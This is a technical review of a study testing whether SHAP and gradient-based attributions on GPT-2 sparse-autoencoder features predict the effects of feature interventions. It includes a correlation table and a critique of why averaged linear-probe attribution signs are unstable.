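Circuit scores are computed for groups of units, so they don't show whether each feature's attribution score matches its effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested individual SAE features on movie reviews. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe to classify reviews as positive or negative using SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They attributed the probes' outputs to these features using SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient. Then they increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

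The table gives rank correlations between the attributions averaged over 2,000 reviews and the effects of these interventions. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, input times gradient | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
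| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Input times gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Size of the probe's weights | −0.01 | – |

The researchers counted six significant results out of 15, but the three attribution methods are identical for a linear probe, so only 11 results are distinct, and four of those are significant. When they repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features, no result was significant after correction. This doesn't rule out a modest correlation, because 20 features are too few to detect one reliably.

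On the neural-network probe, the attribution methods agreed much more with one another than with the interventions. Their rankings correlated at 0.80 for integrated gradients and input times gradient, 0.62 for integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and input times gradient. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they identify causes. This conclusion is sound, because methods that explain the same probe with similar baselines can share errors.

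The low correlations are harder to interpret because the attributions explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's output. A feature may help the probe recognise a positive review without affecting whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful" next, so even a perfect attribution for the probe could correlate poorly with the interventions' effects.

Averaging the linear probe's attributions also makes their signs unreliable. A feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 test reviews and in 100 training reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of this difference is largely due to chance. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.51 and 0.49, the score is 0.04. Another 100 training reviews might have an average of 0.53, which would change the score to −0.04. We should not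 expect such scores to predict the direction of an effect. The probe's weight doesn't have this problem, and since it measures sensitivity, it also better matches an experiment that increases each feature.

When the researchers ablated features that were active in a review, SHAP scores for that review predicted the direction of the effect better than scores averaged across reviews, but the correlations were only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Average scores predicted the size of the effect better for the neural network, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08 for individual scores.

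In a final experiment, the researchers edited reviews to know where the change in sentiment came from. After they added a short positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not about 79% of the time. After they deleted the only emotional word in a review, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-2's logit difference still moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions, so the deleted words did matter. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features by small amounts.

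By contrast, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between attributions and ablation effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. Both were computed for the same output of the same model, with a baseline of zero.
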